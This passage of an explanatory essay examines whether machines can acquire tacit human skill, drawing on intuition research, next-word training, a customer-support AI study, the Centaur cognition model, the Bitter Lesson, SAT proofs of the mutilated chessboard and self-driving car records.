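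A stock trader has fewer reliable patterns to learn, because if public information reliably predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. In a study by Philip Tetlock, experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Feedback can also mislead. One early 20th-century doctor often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues. He was often right because he didn't wash his hands between patients and so infected them himself.

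None of these people could have told by introspection whether their intuition was any good. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence is a poor guide because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is.

Their conditions don't involve brains or bodies, so they should also apply to machines that learn from examples. A machine has something to learn where cues are reliable and outcomes come back quickly. Where there is nothing to learn, the machine and the expert will both do badly, and a machine would only have to be as good as a newspaper reader to match Tetlock's forecasters. An executive's big strategic decisions look more like those forecasts than like nursing, because they are few and their results arrive years later, mixed up with luck. Kahneman and Klein note that many of the gut decisions praised in business books succeeded more through luck than genius.

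A machine may even improve on the person it copies. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg reported on 29 clinicians who had judged from test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He built a simple statistical model of each clinician's judgments. On new cases the model was almost always more accurate than the clinician, apparently because it lacked the inconsistency of human judgment.

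Kahneman and Klein list the economists' favourite example, a left turn into heavy traffic, among the things people do deliberately and with effort. By this classification the turn isn't a pure case of intuition, even though drivers may be unable to write down how they do it.

### Larson on guessing an explanation

Another objection is that recognition covers only situations resembling old ones. The computer scientist Erik Larson made a version of it in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction is working out what follows from what you already accept, induction is generalising from cases, and abduction is guessing at an explanation. If the street is wet, for example, you might guess that it rained, though an open hydrant could also be the cause.

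Larson's argument relies on three premises: ordinary understanding constantly depends on abduction, abduction can't be reduced to deduction or induction, and the AI that people know how to build does only deduction and induction, since hand-written programs deduce and machine learning generalises from data. He claimed that nobody knew how to program abduction and that more data would not help, but he did not claim that a machine could never do it.

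The first premise seems right. The third is the weak one, because it treats how a network learns as a limit on what it can do afterwards. Training by induction may produce a system that proposes explanations, and a language model asked why a street is wet will offer several. Larson could answer that the model is repeating other people's guesses. That is a fair objection to an example as familiar as the wet street, so the test has to be whether a model can propose an explanation nobody has given before.

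Simon gave an older reply to the second premise. Polanyi had argued that to see a good problem at all, you need a tacit sense of what would solve it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Simon answered in 1976 that a way of producing candidates and a way of testing them are enough. Guesses needn't come from any special kind of inference if a test can throw out the bad ones.

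Simon added that rules of thumb, which people can state, would guide the guessing. Chuma and colleagues think that recent programs for games and mathematics support him on the test but not on the rules of thumb. The strongest of these programs are guided by a trained network, and nobody can state what it has learned. Chuma and colleagues are also promoting a computer memory of their own, but this point doesn't depend on it. If they are right, Larson was correct that good guessing doesn't come from written rules, but wrong if he concluded that machines can't do it. His objection still mostly holds for guesses that can't be tested quickly, such as what caused a war, which nobody can rerun, as opposed to whether there is a hydrant outside the window.

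### Felin and Holweg on believing against the data

Kahneman said in 2018 that he saw no reason to set limits on what AI could do. Felin and Holweg quote the remark in *Theory Is All You Need* to dispute it. They think AI predicts from existing data, while people can form a theory that those data don't support and then find new data.

Part of their case is that children and language models learn differently. A child hears roughly 20,000 words a day, or 36.5 million in five years. By their estimate, a large model in early 2024 was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or pieces of text about the size of a word, which would take a person more than 164,000 years to read aloud without a break. This is good evidence that the two learn differently, but it doesn't show that they end up with different abilities, since a student who needs extra hours can still learn the subject.

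Felin and Holweg's more important premise is that new knowledge often starts from a belief at odds with the evidence, which they call a data-belief asymmetry. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin said he had no faith in any aerial navigation except ballooning. Samuel Langley's well-funded flying machine crashed into the Potomac in early December 1903. Anyone predicting from the record of powered attempts would have expected the Wright brothers to fail, but they flew nine days later.

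The Wright brothers did more than believe that flight was possible. They separated the problem into lift, propulsion and control. When their 1901 glider produced much less lift than the published tables implied, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small wings to get better numbers. On this account, they used a theory to decide which data to collect, and a machine that only summarised the existing record would never have collected them.

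But there was also evidence that people could fly. Birds fly, and Otto Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights started from his results, and came to doubt the tables because of how their own glider performed. It is also easy to believe something against the evidence, as inventors of perpetual-motion machines have done. The Wrights stood out because they broke the problem up well and tested the pieces. A machine would have to do that too, and stubbornness alone would not help it.

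The premise that AI learns only from past data is more or less true of a model trained solely to predict the next word of existing text. It's much less true of a program trained by trial and reward, because its own attempts produce new data. In a game or a formal proof, it can easily make millions of attempts. A wing design has to be tested in a wind tunnel or a trustworthy simulation, and many theories about businesses and wars have no comparable test.

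## Learning people's unspoken rules from examples

English speakers say "a big red balloon", not "a red big balloon". Most of them never learned a rule about this and couldn't state one, but they nearly always put size before colour. Anyone with enough English sentences to study could work out the rule.

On the tacit-rules account, much of human skill follows rules that people can't state, but a machine can infer those rules from enough examples of people's behaviour. Autor took this view of machine learning in 2014, when he wrote that it works by "inferring the rules that we tacitly apply but do not explicitly understand".

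In its favour, the account explains why training on examples has done so much better than expert systems, which Brynjolfsson and Li note had limited commercial success (*The Economics of Generative AI*, 2024). If the account is right, the experts had the knowledge but couldn't supply it in the form their interviewers asked for.

It also helps explain the rule of thumb that Susskind took from Andrew Ng, that mental tasks taking under a second are good candidates for automation. Someone who labels one photograph a second produces 3,600 examples in an hour, and most of what went into each judgment is in the photograph, whereas a judge who thinks about each case for a month produces twelve examples a year, and the record leaves out most of the thinking. Some quick judgments are exceptions. You recognise a friend in well under a second because you have met her before, and a photograph of her doesn't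 contain those meetings.

On a strict reading of the account, the machine must learn the same rules that people follow, so matching their behaviour is not enough to confirm the account.

### Predicting the next word

A language model learns from ordinary text, and nobody has to label the examples because the right answer is the next word in the text. According to *Language models and psychological sciences*, the network takes in a stretch of words and assigns a probability to every word that might come next.

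Suppose the text is "She was carrying a red balloon". The network gets everything up to "red" and calculates a score for each word it knows. To turn the scores into probabilities, it raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The training procedure then looks up the word that actually came next and calculates the loss:

loss = −log p(next word)

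The loss is large when the network gives nearly all the probability to a wrong word. With natural logarithms, it is 0 if the network gave the right word a probability of 1, about 0.7 for a probability of one half, and about 4.6 for one in a hundred.

For a small example, suppose the network has a vocabulary of only three words and at first gives "big" the highest score. One correction moves the scores in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Here, it lowers each word's score by that word's probability and then adds 1 to the score of the right word, "balloon".

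| Word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| big | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| balloon | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| bag | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.21 | 0.18 |

The loss falls from 1.55 to 0.72. "Bag" also loses some probability, even though "a red bag" is good English, but it will recover when the network trains on a sentence about a red bag. "Big" will rarely recover, because people rarely write it straight after a colour.

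A real network has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of words or word pieces, and each correction is far smaller. The procedure changes the scores indirectly, by adjusting numbers inside the network that also help produce the scores for other sentences. A correction after "red" therefore slightly changes what the network predicts after "green". After enough corrections, the network puts size before colour, though nobody programmed that rule.

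Cheng compares this to an apprenticeship, where the apprentice watches, tries, and hears "Wrong" from the master until the work is right. The comparison is partly fair, but a master can tell the apprentice whether the work is good, while next-word training only measures how well the network predicted what somebody wrote.

### Passing on the habits of the best workers

In 2020 and 2021, a business-software company gave many of its customer-support agents a tool that suggested what to type. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied the results in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), using data from 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines.

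The work depends on tacit skills that are hard to put into a manual, such as knowing when to ask another question or how to calm someone down. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent most of that time finding out what was wrong. The best agents asked more questions before they offered a solution.

The tool's makers started with GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, and trained it further on past support chats labelled with their outcomes. They gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The tool showed its suggestions only to the agent, who could use, edit or ignore them. It also offered links to the company's technical documents.

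Agents got the tool at different times, partly because only two people could run the training sessions. This let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare how agents' work changed after they got the tool with how it changed over the same months for agents who didn't have it. On average, the tool raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15%, from about two. Managers had some say in who got it first, which could have made its effect look larger than it was, but a small pilot that assigned the tool at random gave similar results.

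The least skilled fifth of agents gained 36%, and the most skilled fifth had no significant gain. New agents with the tool were solving 2.5 problems an hour after two months, which took agents without it eight to ten months. Both results are roughly what you would expect if the tool was passing on the habits of the best agents, who already had them. The best agents may have done slightly worse with the tool, since slightly fewer of their chats ended in a solution and their customers were slightly less satisfied.

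More direct evidence from software outages suggests that some agents picked up the habits themselves. When the software failed, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy.

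Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar the agents' writing was, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning. The similarity between low-skill and high-skill agents rose from 0.55 without the tool to 0.61 with it. That rise is half the difference between 0.55 and 0.67, the score for an agent's own chats from one month to the next. But the topics customers raised could also have changed, and they call this analysis "only suggestive".

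It isn't clear how much of the gain came from tacit knowledge. A link to the right document passes on knowledge that somebody had already written down. The makers had also trained the tool to prefer sympathetic replies, so it didn't have to learn that habit from the chats. Most of the gain was in speed. The share of chats that ended in a solution rose by only 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

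A later field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba suggests the same thing. Its agents handled short after-sales chats, several at once, under fairly standard procedures. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that an AI tool improved how agents interacted with customers but not how they resolved customers' problems, and that it disrupted the work of the top performers. Perhaps the tool had less to pass on because the procedures already covered how to resolve most cases.

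### Centaur and the psychology experiments

Support chats show whether a tool helps, but they aren't a clean test of whether a machine has learned the rules people follow. Psychology experiments are a cleaner test because they record each choice and what the person had seen before making it.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, put 160 such experiments into plain English. The experiments record more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as gambling, memorising and sorting things into categories. The researchers used these transcripts to fine-tune Llama, an open language model from Meta, and called the result Centaur. The model learned by predicting the next word, but only the words that recorded a person's choice counted towards the loss. This trained Centaur to predict people's choices, whether or not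 those choices were good.

Binz and colleagues held out a tenth of the participants for testing. On those people's choices, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the untuned Llama and 0.56 for the models psychologists had built for particular tasks. When the logarithm is undone, Centaur typically gave the choice a person made a probability of about 0.64, compared with about 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one experiment.

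The harder tests used experiments missing from the training data. One replaced the spaceships in a familiar task with magic carpets, and Centaur's loss was 0.51, against 0.61 for the psychologists' model. In another, people chose between three options, where the closest training experiments had two. Centaur's loss was 0.42, while the psychologists' model did badly, at 0.98. Binz and colleagues had also deliberately left out logical reasoning, and on that Centaur's loss was 1.65, against 1.92 for Llama. These results are hard to explain as memorised answers, so Centaur must have learned something about how people choose that carries over to new tasks.

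Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like a person. Someone might pick the left-hand slot machine 55 times, notice that it has stopped paying, and then pick the right-hand one 45 times. A program that always predicts the person's previous choice would get 98 of the 99 choices after the first right, but if it played by itself, it would never switch machines.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, tested Centaur for this weakness by feeding its own choices back to it. In one task, an option paid out 80% of the time for 50 rounds and 20% afterwards. People and animals switch within several rounds. Centaur adapted only weakly, and in some runs it stuck with the same option to the end. The untuned Llama predicted choices less well but switched more convincingly. (The choices in this comparison came from a standard model of learning,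 not from real participants, so it is indirect evidence about people.)

Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices, with better results. In a gambling task where people have either one or six free choices, it won 54.1 points on average, close to people's 52.8, and explored the unfamiliar option about as much as they did. Namazova and colleagues used the same task but looked at how the choices changed from round to round. People explore more when they have six choices left, because they have time to use what they find out, and their choices then improve. Centaur showed neither pattern clearly, even though its averages were close to people's.

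One card-sorting test that was not in Centaur's training data requires the player to work out an unstated sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur did worse on this test than a small model built for it, both at predicting people's choices and when playing the test itself. It kept using rules that had stopped working much more often than people do, and it also dropped rules that still worked much more often.

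Even if a later version fixed all this, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, would still object to treating prediction as an explanation of how people think. They point out that Binz and colleagues called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition in a 2024 draft, then toned the claim down in the published version. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that judging a tuned model requires looking carefully at the data used to tune it.

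Response times show why the objection matters. Centaur's uncertainty about a choice predicted how long people took over it better than the rival models did, although nobody had trained it on response times. This could be a sign of a shared process, but it could also arise without one, because people take longer over choices that divide them, and Centaur was trained to predict which choices divide people. A table of how often people picked each option would also predict slow responses, even though it has no thought process.

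Centaur may still be useful to psychologists without thinking as people do. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) claims that theories built on simulated data can generalise to humans, which is a claim about results rather than about how Centaur thinks. AI agents designed experiments, Centaur supplied 25 simulated participants for each, and the resulting theories were then tested in ten experiments with real people.

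### What the examples leave out

Customer support is unusually well suited to learning from examples because the whole job is done at a keyboard. Much skilled work leaves no such record. Cheng retells the old Chinese story of Cook Ding, who carves an ox by adjusting the angle of his wrist to the gap between the bones, the direction of the muscle and the wear on his blade. If Ding wrote a cookbook, none of those adjustments would be in it. A video would show his wrist but not how hard he pressed. According to the tacit-rules account, the rules are present in people's behaviour, but this helps a machine only when somebody records the right part of that behaviour.

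Training a network to imitate people also pushes it toward their level of skill. Suppose that in some situation 70% of workers do the right thing and 30% make the same mistake. A network that gives the right action a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. Raising that probability to 0.9 would increase the loss to 0.76. Because training reduces the loss, it pushes the network to make the mistake as often as people do.

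An imitator can still do better than the people it imitates. If the network always takes the most likely action, it will be right every time in this situation, much as Goldberg's statistical models beat the clinicians they copied. This approach fails where most people are wrong, and it can't produce a good action that nobody in the examples has tried. To go further, a machine needs some measure of success besides resemblance to people, as when AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, started from human games and then improved by playing itself. The support tool also used such a measure to a small extent, since its makers had labelled the chats by outcome and favoured the top performers.

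The supply of good examples may also shrink. In the support study, the best agents followed more of the tool's suggestions over time, although the suggestions helped them little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that if top workers stop coming up with their own solutions, later versions of the tool will have fewer to learn from. They found no sign of this during the study, but a tool trained mostly on its own earlier advice would have trouble with a new kind of software fault.

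### Rules that nobody can read

Even when training works, the network is opaque, so nobody gets the rules in a form they can use. For example, the support tool's makers couldn't look inside the network to find out when the best agents ask another question.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described the turn to learning from examples in a 2021 article in *Communications of the ACM*, "Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge". According to Cheng, the failure of expert systems had confirmed Polanyi's point on a large scale. But a system can rely too much on examples, because a good deal of what people know is explicit. A support tool that infers a tax rate from thousands of old chats may give last year's rate, when somebody could have given it the new one.

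Cheng's own argument is that a model's most valuable abilities are the ones nobody can write as rules. It rests partly on the failure of expert systems and partly on Cook Ding. Cheng thinks Ding can't write down his skill because "if…then" rules divide the world into separate cases, while everything in his cutting varies smoothly and depends on everything else. The best angle for the wrist depends on the gap, the gap depends on how far the blade has gone in, and that depends on the earlier angle and force. Cheng considers this a deeper obstacle than the one usually given, that there are too many conditions to list.

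This is a good reason to expect a rulebook for carving to fail, but it doesn't show that no readable description could exist. The planets also move smoothly and all pull on one another, yet the equations for their motion are short. People have to find out case by case whether a skill has a short description.

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes GeCCo, a system that prompts a language model to write theories of people's choices as short computer programs, without tuning it on those choices. On some of the tasks in Centaur's collection, the programs matched or beat both Centaur and the best models psychologists had written by hand, and a person can read them. Choosing between slot machines takes much less skill than calming an angry customer, though, and a readable program that could calm the customer would challenge Cheng's view far more seriously.

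## Reaching the same results by different rules

A machine that learns from examples may pick up the rules people unconsciously follow, or it may find other rules that give the same answers. Susskind bases his argument on those other rules. For any given job, the rules a machine could follow outnumber the ones people do follow. So people's inability to explain a skill is an obstacle only if the machine must do the job their way.

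He thinks economists missed this because one of their claims had become stricter. In 2003 they said only that a machine needs explicit rules. By 2014, Autor's account of programming also required those rules to come from people who understood the task. Only the later claim implies that machines cannot do tasks that take tacit skill.

The idea that a machine must work as people do is close to one that Autor and colleagues called a fallacy in a 2003 footnote on cash machines. A cash machine checks a PIN instead of a signature, so the bank can decide whether to hand over the money without anyone explaining how a teller recognises a forgery.

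Susskind later called the mistake the "artificial intelligence fallacy". In a 2019 talk reported by HR Magazine, he quoted one of the founders of AI as saying "there are lots of ways of being smart that aren't smart like us".

A bigger set of rules isn't necessarily easier to search, though. Nearly all the rules a machine could use to drive a car would crash it, and somebody still has to find one that works. The argument removes one reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't show that the wait will be short.

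It also shows only that a machine's rules need not resemble ours. The skin-cancer system from Susskind's paper may have learned to detect the same ragged borders and uneven colours that dermatologists look for. Susskind replies in a footnote that if nobody can check whether the rules are alike, an explanation of the machine's success should allow that they may differ. That's reasonable, but it leaves open how much they differ.

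### Does "routinisable" predict anything?

Susskind proposes replacing the term "routine" with "routinisable". A task is routinisable if it is feasible to compose a routine that lets a machine do it, whether or not people do it that way. He hypothesises that machines replace workers in routinisable tasks and complement them in the rest, and that the set of routinisable tasks changes over time.

The older hypothesis then becomes a special case, in which a machine must follow the same rules as a person. People could give such a machine a routine for a task only if they could state the rules they follow themselves, so the routinisable tasks would be exactly the routine ones. If a machine can follow different rules, people's ability to state their own is just one sign that it might manage the task.

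This is tidier than the old hypothesis, but it is hard to see what could refute it. Cutting hair would count as routinisable if a machine ever learned to do it, and as not routinisable if none ever did. Economists who said that automated tasks had been "more routine than we realised" had the same problem.

Forecasting requires features that you can observe before a machine succeeds. Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026), in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, list such features for one kind of work, writing a separate program for each type of problem. They expect AI agents to do this well and safely if the problems vary enough for specialised programs to be worthwhile, if there is a measure of performance such as speed, and if a computer can check the answers efficiently. They also name data compression and compilation (translating code into instructions for a processor) as candidates.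 Poor results on those tasks would count against the list, whereas no comparable result could count against "routinisable" as a predictor.

### The Bitter Lesson

Susskind says that machines don't have to work as people do. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, said that trying to make them do so is usually a waste of time. He described a pattern in seventy years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a task into their systems, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton explained that computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can make good use of extra computation will win over any period a little longer than a typical research project.

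Besides chess and Go, Sutton's examples include a speech recognition competition that the US defence research agency sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. The winners used statistical models that did more computing and relied less on such knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs to look for edges or simple solid shapes, but later replaced them with trained networks. Sutton concluded that programs modelled on researchers' ideas about their own thinking are eventually outperformed.

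The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, replied within about a week that human ingenuity had only moved to other parts of the work. People designed the front end of image-labeling networks to treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. They also choose the rest of the network's structure, collect the training pictures and write the labels. Where they leave something out, the network can fail badly. One network for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with some tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. Brooks said no person would do this, because people know that stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

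He also complained about how much energy the approach needed. By his figures, the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts and a human brain uses 20, and chips were no longer improving at their old pace. AI's growth since 2019 makes this look like the weaker half of his reply, at least as a forecast that energy needs would soon stop the approach.

Sutton had already partly conceded this when he wrote that modern vision networks keep "certain kinds of invariances". But he also listed symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in. He seems to have confused knowledge about how people think with knowledge about the world. A cat is still a cat in the corner of a photograph, and a designer can use that fact about photographs without any theory of human vision.

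Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, tested a fact of this kind. They trained networks to predict the forces on the atoms in a molecule. If you rotate the molecule, the forces rotate with it. Some of the networks had this built in to various degrees, and one had to learn it from 34 million examples. In each case the error fell with the amount of computation, C, roughly as

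error = F × C^(−γ)

where F and γ are numbers that depend on the network's design. If Sutton were right about symmetry, the built-in version should give a head start that matters less and less. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found instead that γ itself was larger for networks with more symmetry built in, so their lead grew. To see how much that matters, take invented values of 0.1 and 0.2. With a hundred times more computation, the first network's error falls to 63% of what it was, and the second's to 40%.

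Rewarding a network for respecting the symmetry didn't give the same benefit as building it in. But all the networks tested fitted on a single graphics processor, and Sutton's claim is about the long run.

Newer evidence also supports Sutton. *Ring-Zero* (2026) describes training a language model by trial and reward at two sizes. The developers had to design an extra reward to get the smaller model, with 104 billion adjustable numbers, to set out its reasoning clearly and check its own answers. The larger model, with a trillion, came to do both without the extra reward. Sutton would have expected this result, and the knowledge the developers stopped building in was about how to think. However, this is their own account and compares only two sizes.

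*Epistemic Compression* (2026) places the limit elsewhere, arguing that more computation helps a model fit the data it has, but that simple methods with built-in expert knowledge do better when the world changes. That depends on whether the knowledge stays true. Forces will still rotate with a molecule next year, but a built-in tax rate may be out of date. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) raises another objection: to train a program on its work, a company has to define good work and measure what goes into it, and many companies can do neither.

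A machine can follow Sutton's lesson and still specialize. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but points out that a program that predicts how proteins fold still gains from concentrating on proteins, even if its builders need to know less and less about them.

### Changing the surroundings or the question

A machine may also succeed because people have changed the task. Herbert Simon wrote in 1960 that control over the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Factory robots fit windscreens to new cars, but repair companies send technicians to replace broken ones. On the assembly line, every car arrives in the same place with an empty frame, while the technician has to remove the broken glass and prepare whatever frame is there.

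Autor used this idea in 2014 to explain several cases where machines seemed to have mastered work that depends on tacit knowledge. His clearest case is a warehouse system from Kiva, a company that Amazon had bought two years earlier. In an ordinary warehouse, people walk and climb among the shelves to find each item and take it down. Robots couldn't do that, so Kiva's robots bring the shelves to the people. Each robot drives under a rack, lifts it slightly and carries it across a flat floor to a packing area, where a laser pointer shows a worker which object to take. People still do the work that needs human hands and eyes, but there is less of it.

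People have long changed their surroundings to suit machines. Ordinary cars need smooth ground, so Americans have paved an area about the size of Ohio, mostly for roads and parking.

Autor said that controlling the environment "bows to" Polanyi's paradox, whereas machine learning is an attempt to get around it. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal scholar John Danaher objected that engineers can combine the two by simplifying a workplace and then training machines on data from it. He also thought Autor was too quick to assume that machines unlike humans are limited. For example, a swarm of drones with spray nozzles could put a house painter out of work without climbing a ladder or using a brush.

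You can also change the question instead of the surroundings. In the 2019 talk, Susskind advised people to ask what problem judgment solves, rather than whether a machine can exercise it. His answer was uncertainty. A machine can then try to predict, for instance, whether a borrower will repay a loan, without anyone needing to know why a bank manager takes a liking to an applicant. Anyone can check the prediction a few years later.

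The danger is that the new question isn't quite the same as the old one. A program that predicts a judge's rulings may be right 90% of the time and still not help a judge decide how she ought to rule. If the legislature changes the law, the program will keep predicting rulings based on the old law until it has seen enough rulings under the new one.

### Thirty-one dominoes

A chessboard puzzle shows how much can depend on how someone represents a problem. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from an ordinary 64-square board leaves 62. If each domino covers two neighbouring squares, can 31 dominoes cover the board?

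Thirty-one dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. Most people start by laying dominoes, because 62 squares remain and each domino covers two. But every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 squares of each. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

This is easy to follow but hard to think of. *In Search of Insight* (1990), by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, examines how people come to think of it. Some subjects got a plain grid, some a coloured one, and some a grid with words on the squares in the same alternating pattern, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". The plain grid gave people the most trouble and "bread" and "butter" the least, presumably because people don't expect those words on a chessboard and wonder what they are for. One student worked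 on the problem for 18 hours and filled 61 pages of a notebook without solving it.

Kaplan and Simon thought that people who solve the problem stop searching through arrangements of dominoes and start searching for a better way to represent it. It helps to notice what stays the same across failed attempts, for instance that the two leftover squares are always the same colour. If this is right, the flash of insight is also a search, through ways of representing the problem.

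A simple program can solve the problem on a board of this size without the insight. It finds the first empty square, reading along the rows, and lays a domino either across or down, the only two options because the squares above and to the left are already full. When it gets stuck, it goes back and tries the other way. With at most two choices for each of 31 dominoes, there are at most about two billion sequences, which a modern computer can try quickly. But on a board with 20 squares to a side, the same limit is a number with 60 digits. Many of those sequences would hit a dead end early, but the number that remain still grows far too fast for a computer to try them all on large boards.

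It helps if the program fills the board one column at a time and stores only which dominoes stick out into the next column. Dominoes can stick out of a column of eight squares in only 256 ways, and out of a column of 20 in about a million, however the program filled the earlier columns.

A matching algorithm does better still. It treats the puzzle as pairing each square with a neighbour. It starts with any pairs it can make, then looks for a chain of swaps that would make room for one more. On the cut-down board it gets to 30 pairs, finds no chain that leads to a 31st, and stops. The time this takes grows modestly with the size of the board, and the algorithm works the same way whether or not the board can be covered. It also works on boards where counting colours doesn't help. For example, if you cut away both neighbours of a corner square and two squares of the other colour somewhere else,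 the colours balance but no domino can cover the corner, and the algorithm finds that the board can't be covered.

So there is a quick mechanical solution, but somebody had to see that each domino pairs two squares. The puzzle is much harder for a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that gets only a list of logical conditions. It takes statements built from "and", "or" and "not" and looks for a way to make them all true. For the chessboard, each border between two squares has a true-or-false variable, which is true if a domino lies across that border. The conditions require each square to have exactly one such border. If no solution exists, the solver should produce a proof of that.

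Many proofs of this sort rely on a step called resolution, which lets you conclude "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Each step is trivial, and enough of them will settle any such problem. But *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) cites a theorem that the length of any resolution proof for the cut-down chessboard must grow exponentially with the size of the board. Roughly speaking, resolution has no compact way to express that there are 32 squares of one color and 30 of the other, so the proof has to go through the cases.

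The solution is to let the proof introduce new variables that stand for combinations of the old ones, so that it can build up something like a running count. The 2021 solver does this, and it too benefited greatly from working through the board column by column.

Bryant, Battleman and Heule (2026), in *Apply All, Prove Once*, shortened the proofs further. They noticed that solvers' proofs often repeat the same pattern of reasoning with different variables, sometimes over hundreds of millions of steps. A mathematician would prove the pattern once as a lemma and then cite it. Their proof format allows this, though it doesn't supply the lemmas, and a program converts the result into a standard proof that existing checkers can verify. With this format they handled boards more than 1,000 squares to a side. For boards of 380 or more squares to a side, the proof is smaller than the statement of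 the problem.

A machine can also use an argument that people hadn't been using. In *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), a clear example of Susskind's point, Heule, Kiesl and Biere gave a short proof that doesn't count colours. Wherever two dominoes fill a two-by-two block, you can rotate the pair 90 degrees without disturbing the rest of the board. So you may assume that such pairs always lie the same way, which rules out many arrangements at once. They chose this argument because it is much easier for a computer to find than the colouring, even though most people would find the colouring simpler.

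People chose the representation in all these cases, but Green and colleagues had AI agents choose it. They gave an agent sample problems from each of 189 families and asked it to write a solver for that family from scratch. Many of the resulting programs identify the original problem behind the logical conditions and then use a different method. One identifies problems about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them impossible by showing that there are more rooks than rows. Counting also replaces search for the cut-down chessboard.

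The solvers cost $37 each on average. On average across the families, they ran about five times as fast as the best of four competition-winning general solvers, including the time to check the answers. A solver made from more than a hundred of the prototypes won a track of the 2026 SAT Competition. Independent checkers verified the answers, so nobody had to trust the agents' programs.

It is harder to say how much insight this took, because the colouring argument has been in print for decades and language models have been trained on the literature on SAT solvers. An agent that recognises the chessboard problem in a list of conditions and recalls the argument is doing what Simon thought experts do, whereas Kaplan and Simon's subjects had to find the argument without having seen it.

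### Driving on a map

Driving was the economists' favourite example of a tacit skill, but in 2014 Autor argued that Google's self-driving car hadn't really acquired it, and compared the car to "a train running on invisible tracks". Engineers had made maps by hand, with the exact position of every road, signal, sign and fixed obstacle. The car compared these maps with readings from its sensors, including a lidar, which measures distances by bouncing laser light off objects. It could brake or steer to avoid other cars and pedestrians. But if it met a detour, or a police officer directing traffic where the map had a traffic light, the person in the driver's seat had to take over.

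The comparison with a train works well for the road but poorly for traffic. A map shows the car where the junction is and which light to look at, but not whether an oncoming van is about to slow down, which is most of what makes a left turn difficult. A train doesn't have this problem because nothing comes the other way on its track.

Tesla instead set out to make cars drive themselves using cameras, without lidar or detailed maps. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019. In 2024 the company replaced most of its hand-written driving code with a network trained on video of people driving. This is close to the tacit-rules account, since the network learns from what drivers did. Tesla's approach differs from Google's in degree, because Google's cars also have cameras and use trained networks to interpret sensor data.

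So far the cars with maps and lidar have the longer record. Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, which opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020. In February 2026 it said it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Tesla began a small service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and in January 2026 it began running some cars there without one. By then its cars had driven far too few miles without an employee on board to allow a useful comparison with Waymo.

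Kusano and colleagues, most of them at Waymo, compared the company's cars with human drivers in the same cities over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025. The cars had crashes with serious injuries 85% less often than people did, and injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, the setting of the economists' bakery truck example, 96% less often. In the company's later figures, which cover 127 million miles up to September 2025, the rate of serious crashes was 91% below the human rate.

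These figures come from Waymo itself, but the differences are too large to be explained by modest errors in the human estimates. Americans suffer a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so even 127 million miles is too few to compare death rates. The figures also cover only places where Waymo chose to operate, and its main cities have very little snow. On average in those places, the machine has done better than human drivers, but it is reasonable to want more evidence before expecting the same in a snowy city such as Winnipeg.

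When a Waymo car's software can't interpret a situation confidently, it can also send a question to a person at a remote centre, who looks through the car's cameras and answers while the car continues to drive itself. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they got through thousands of them. But some requested confirmation first, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers were delayed. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended the service. Most human drivers got through the same dark signals by watching one another.

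## Chess and Go as a test of both routes

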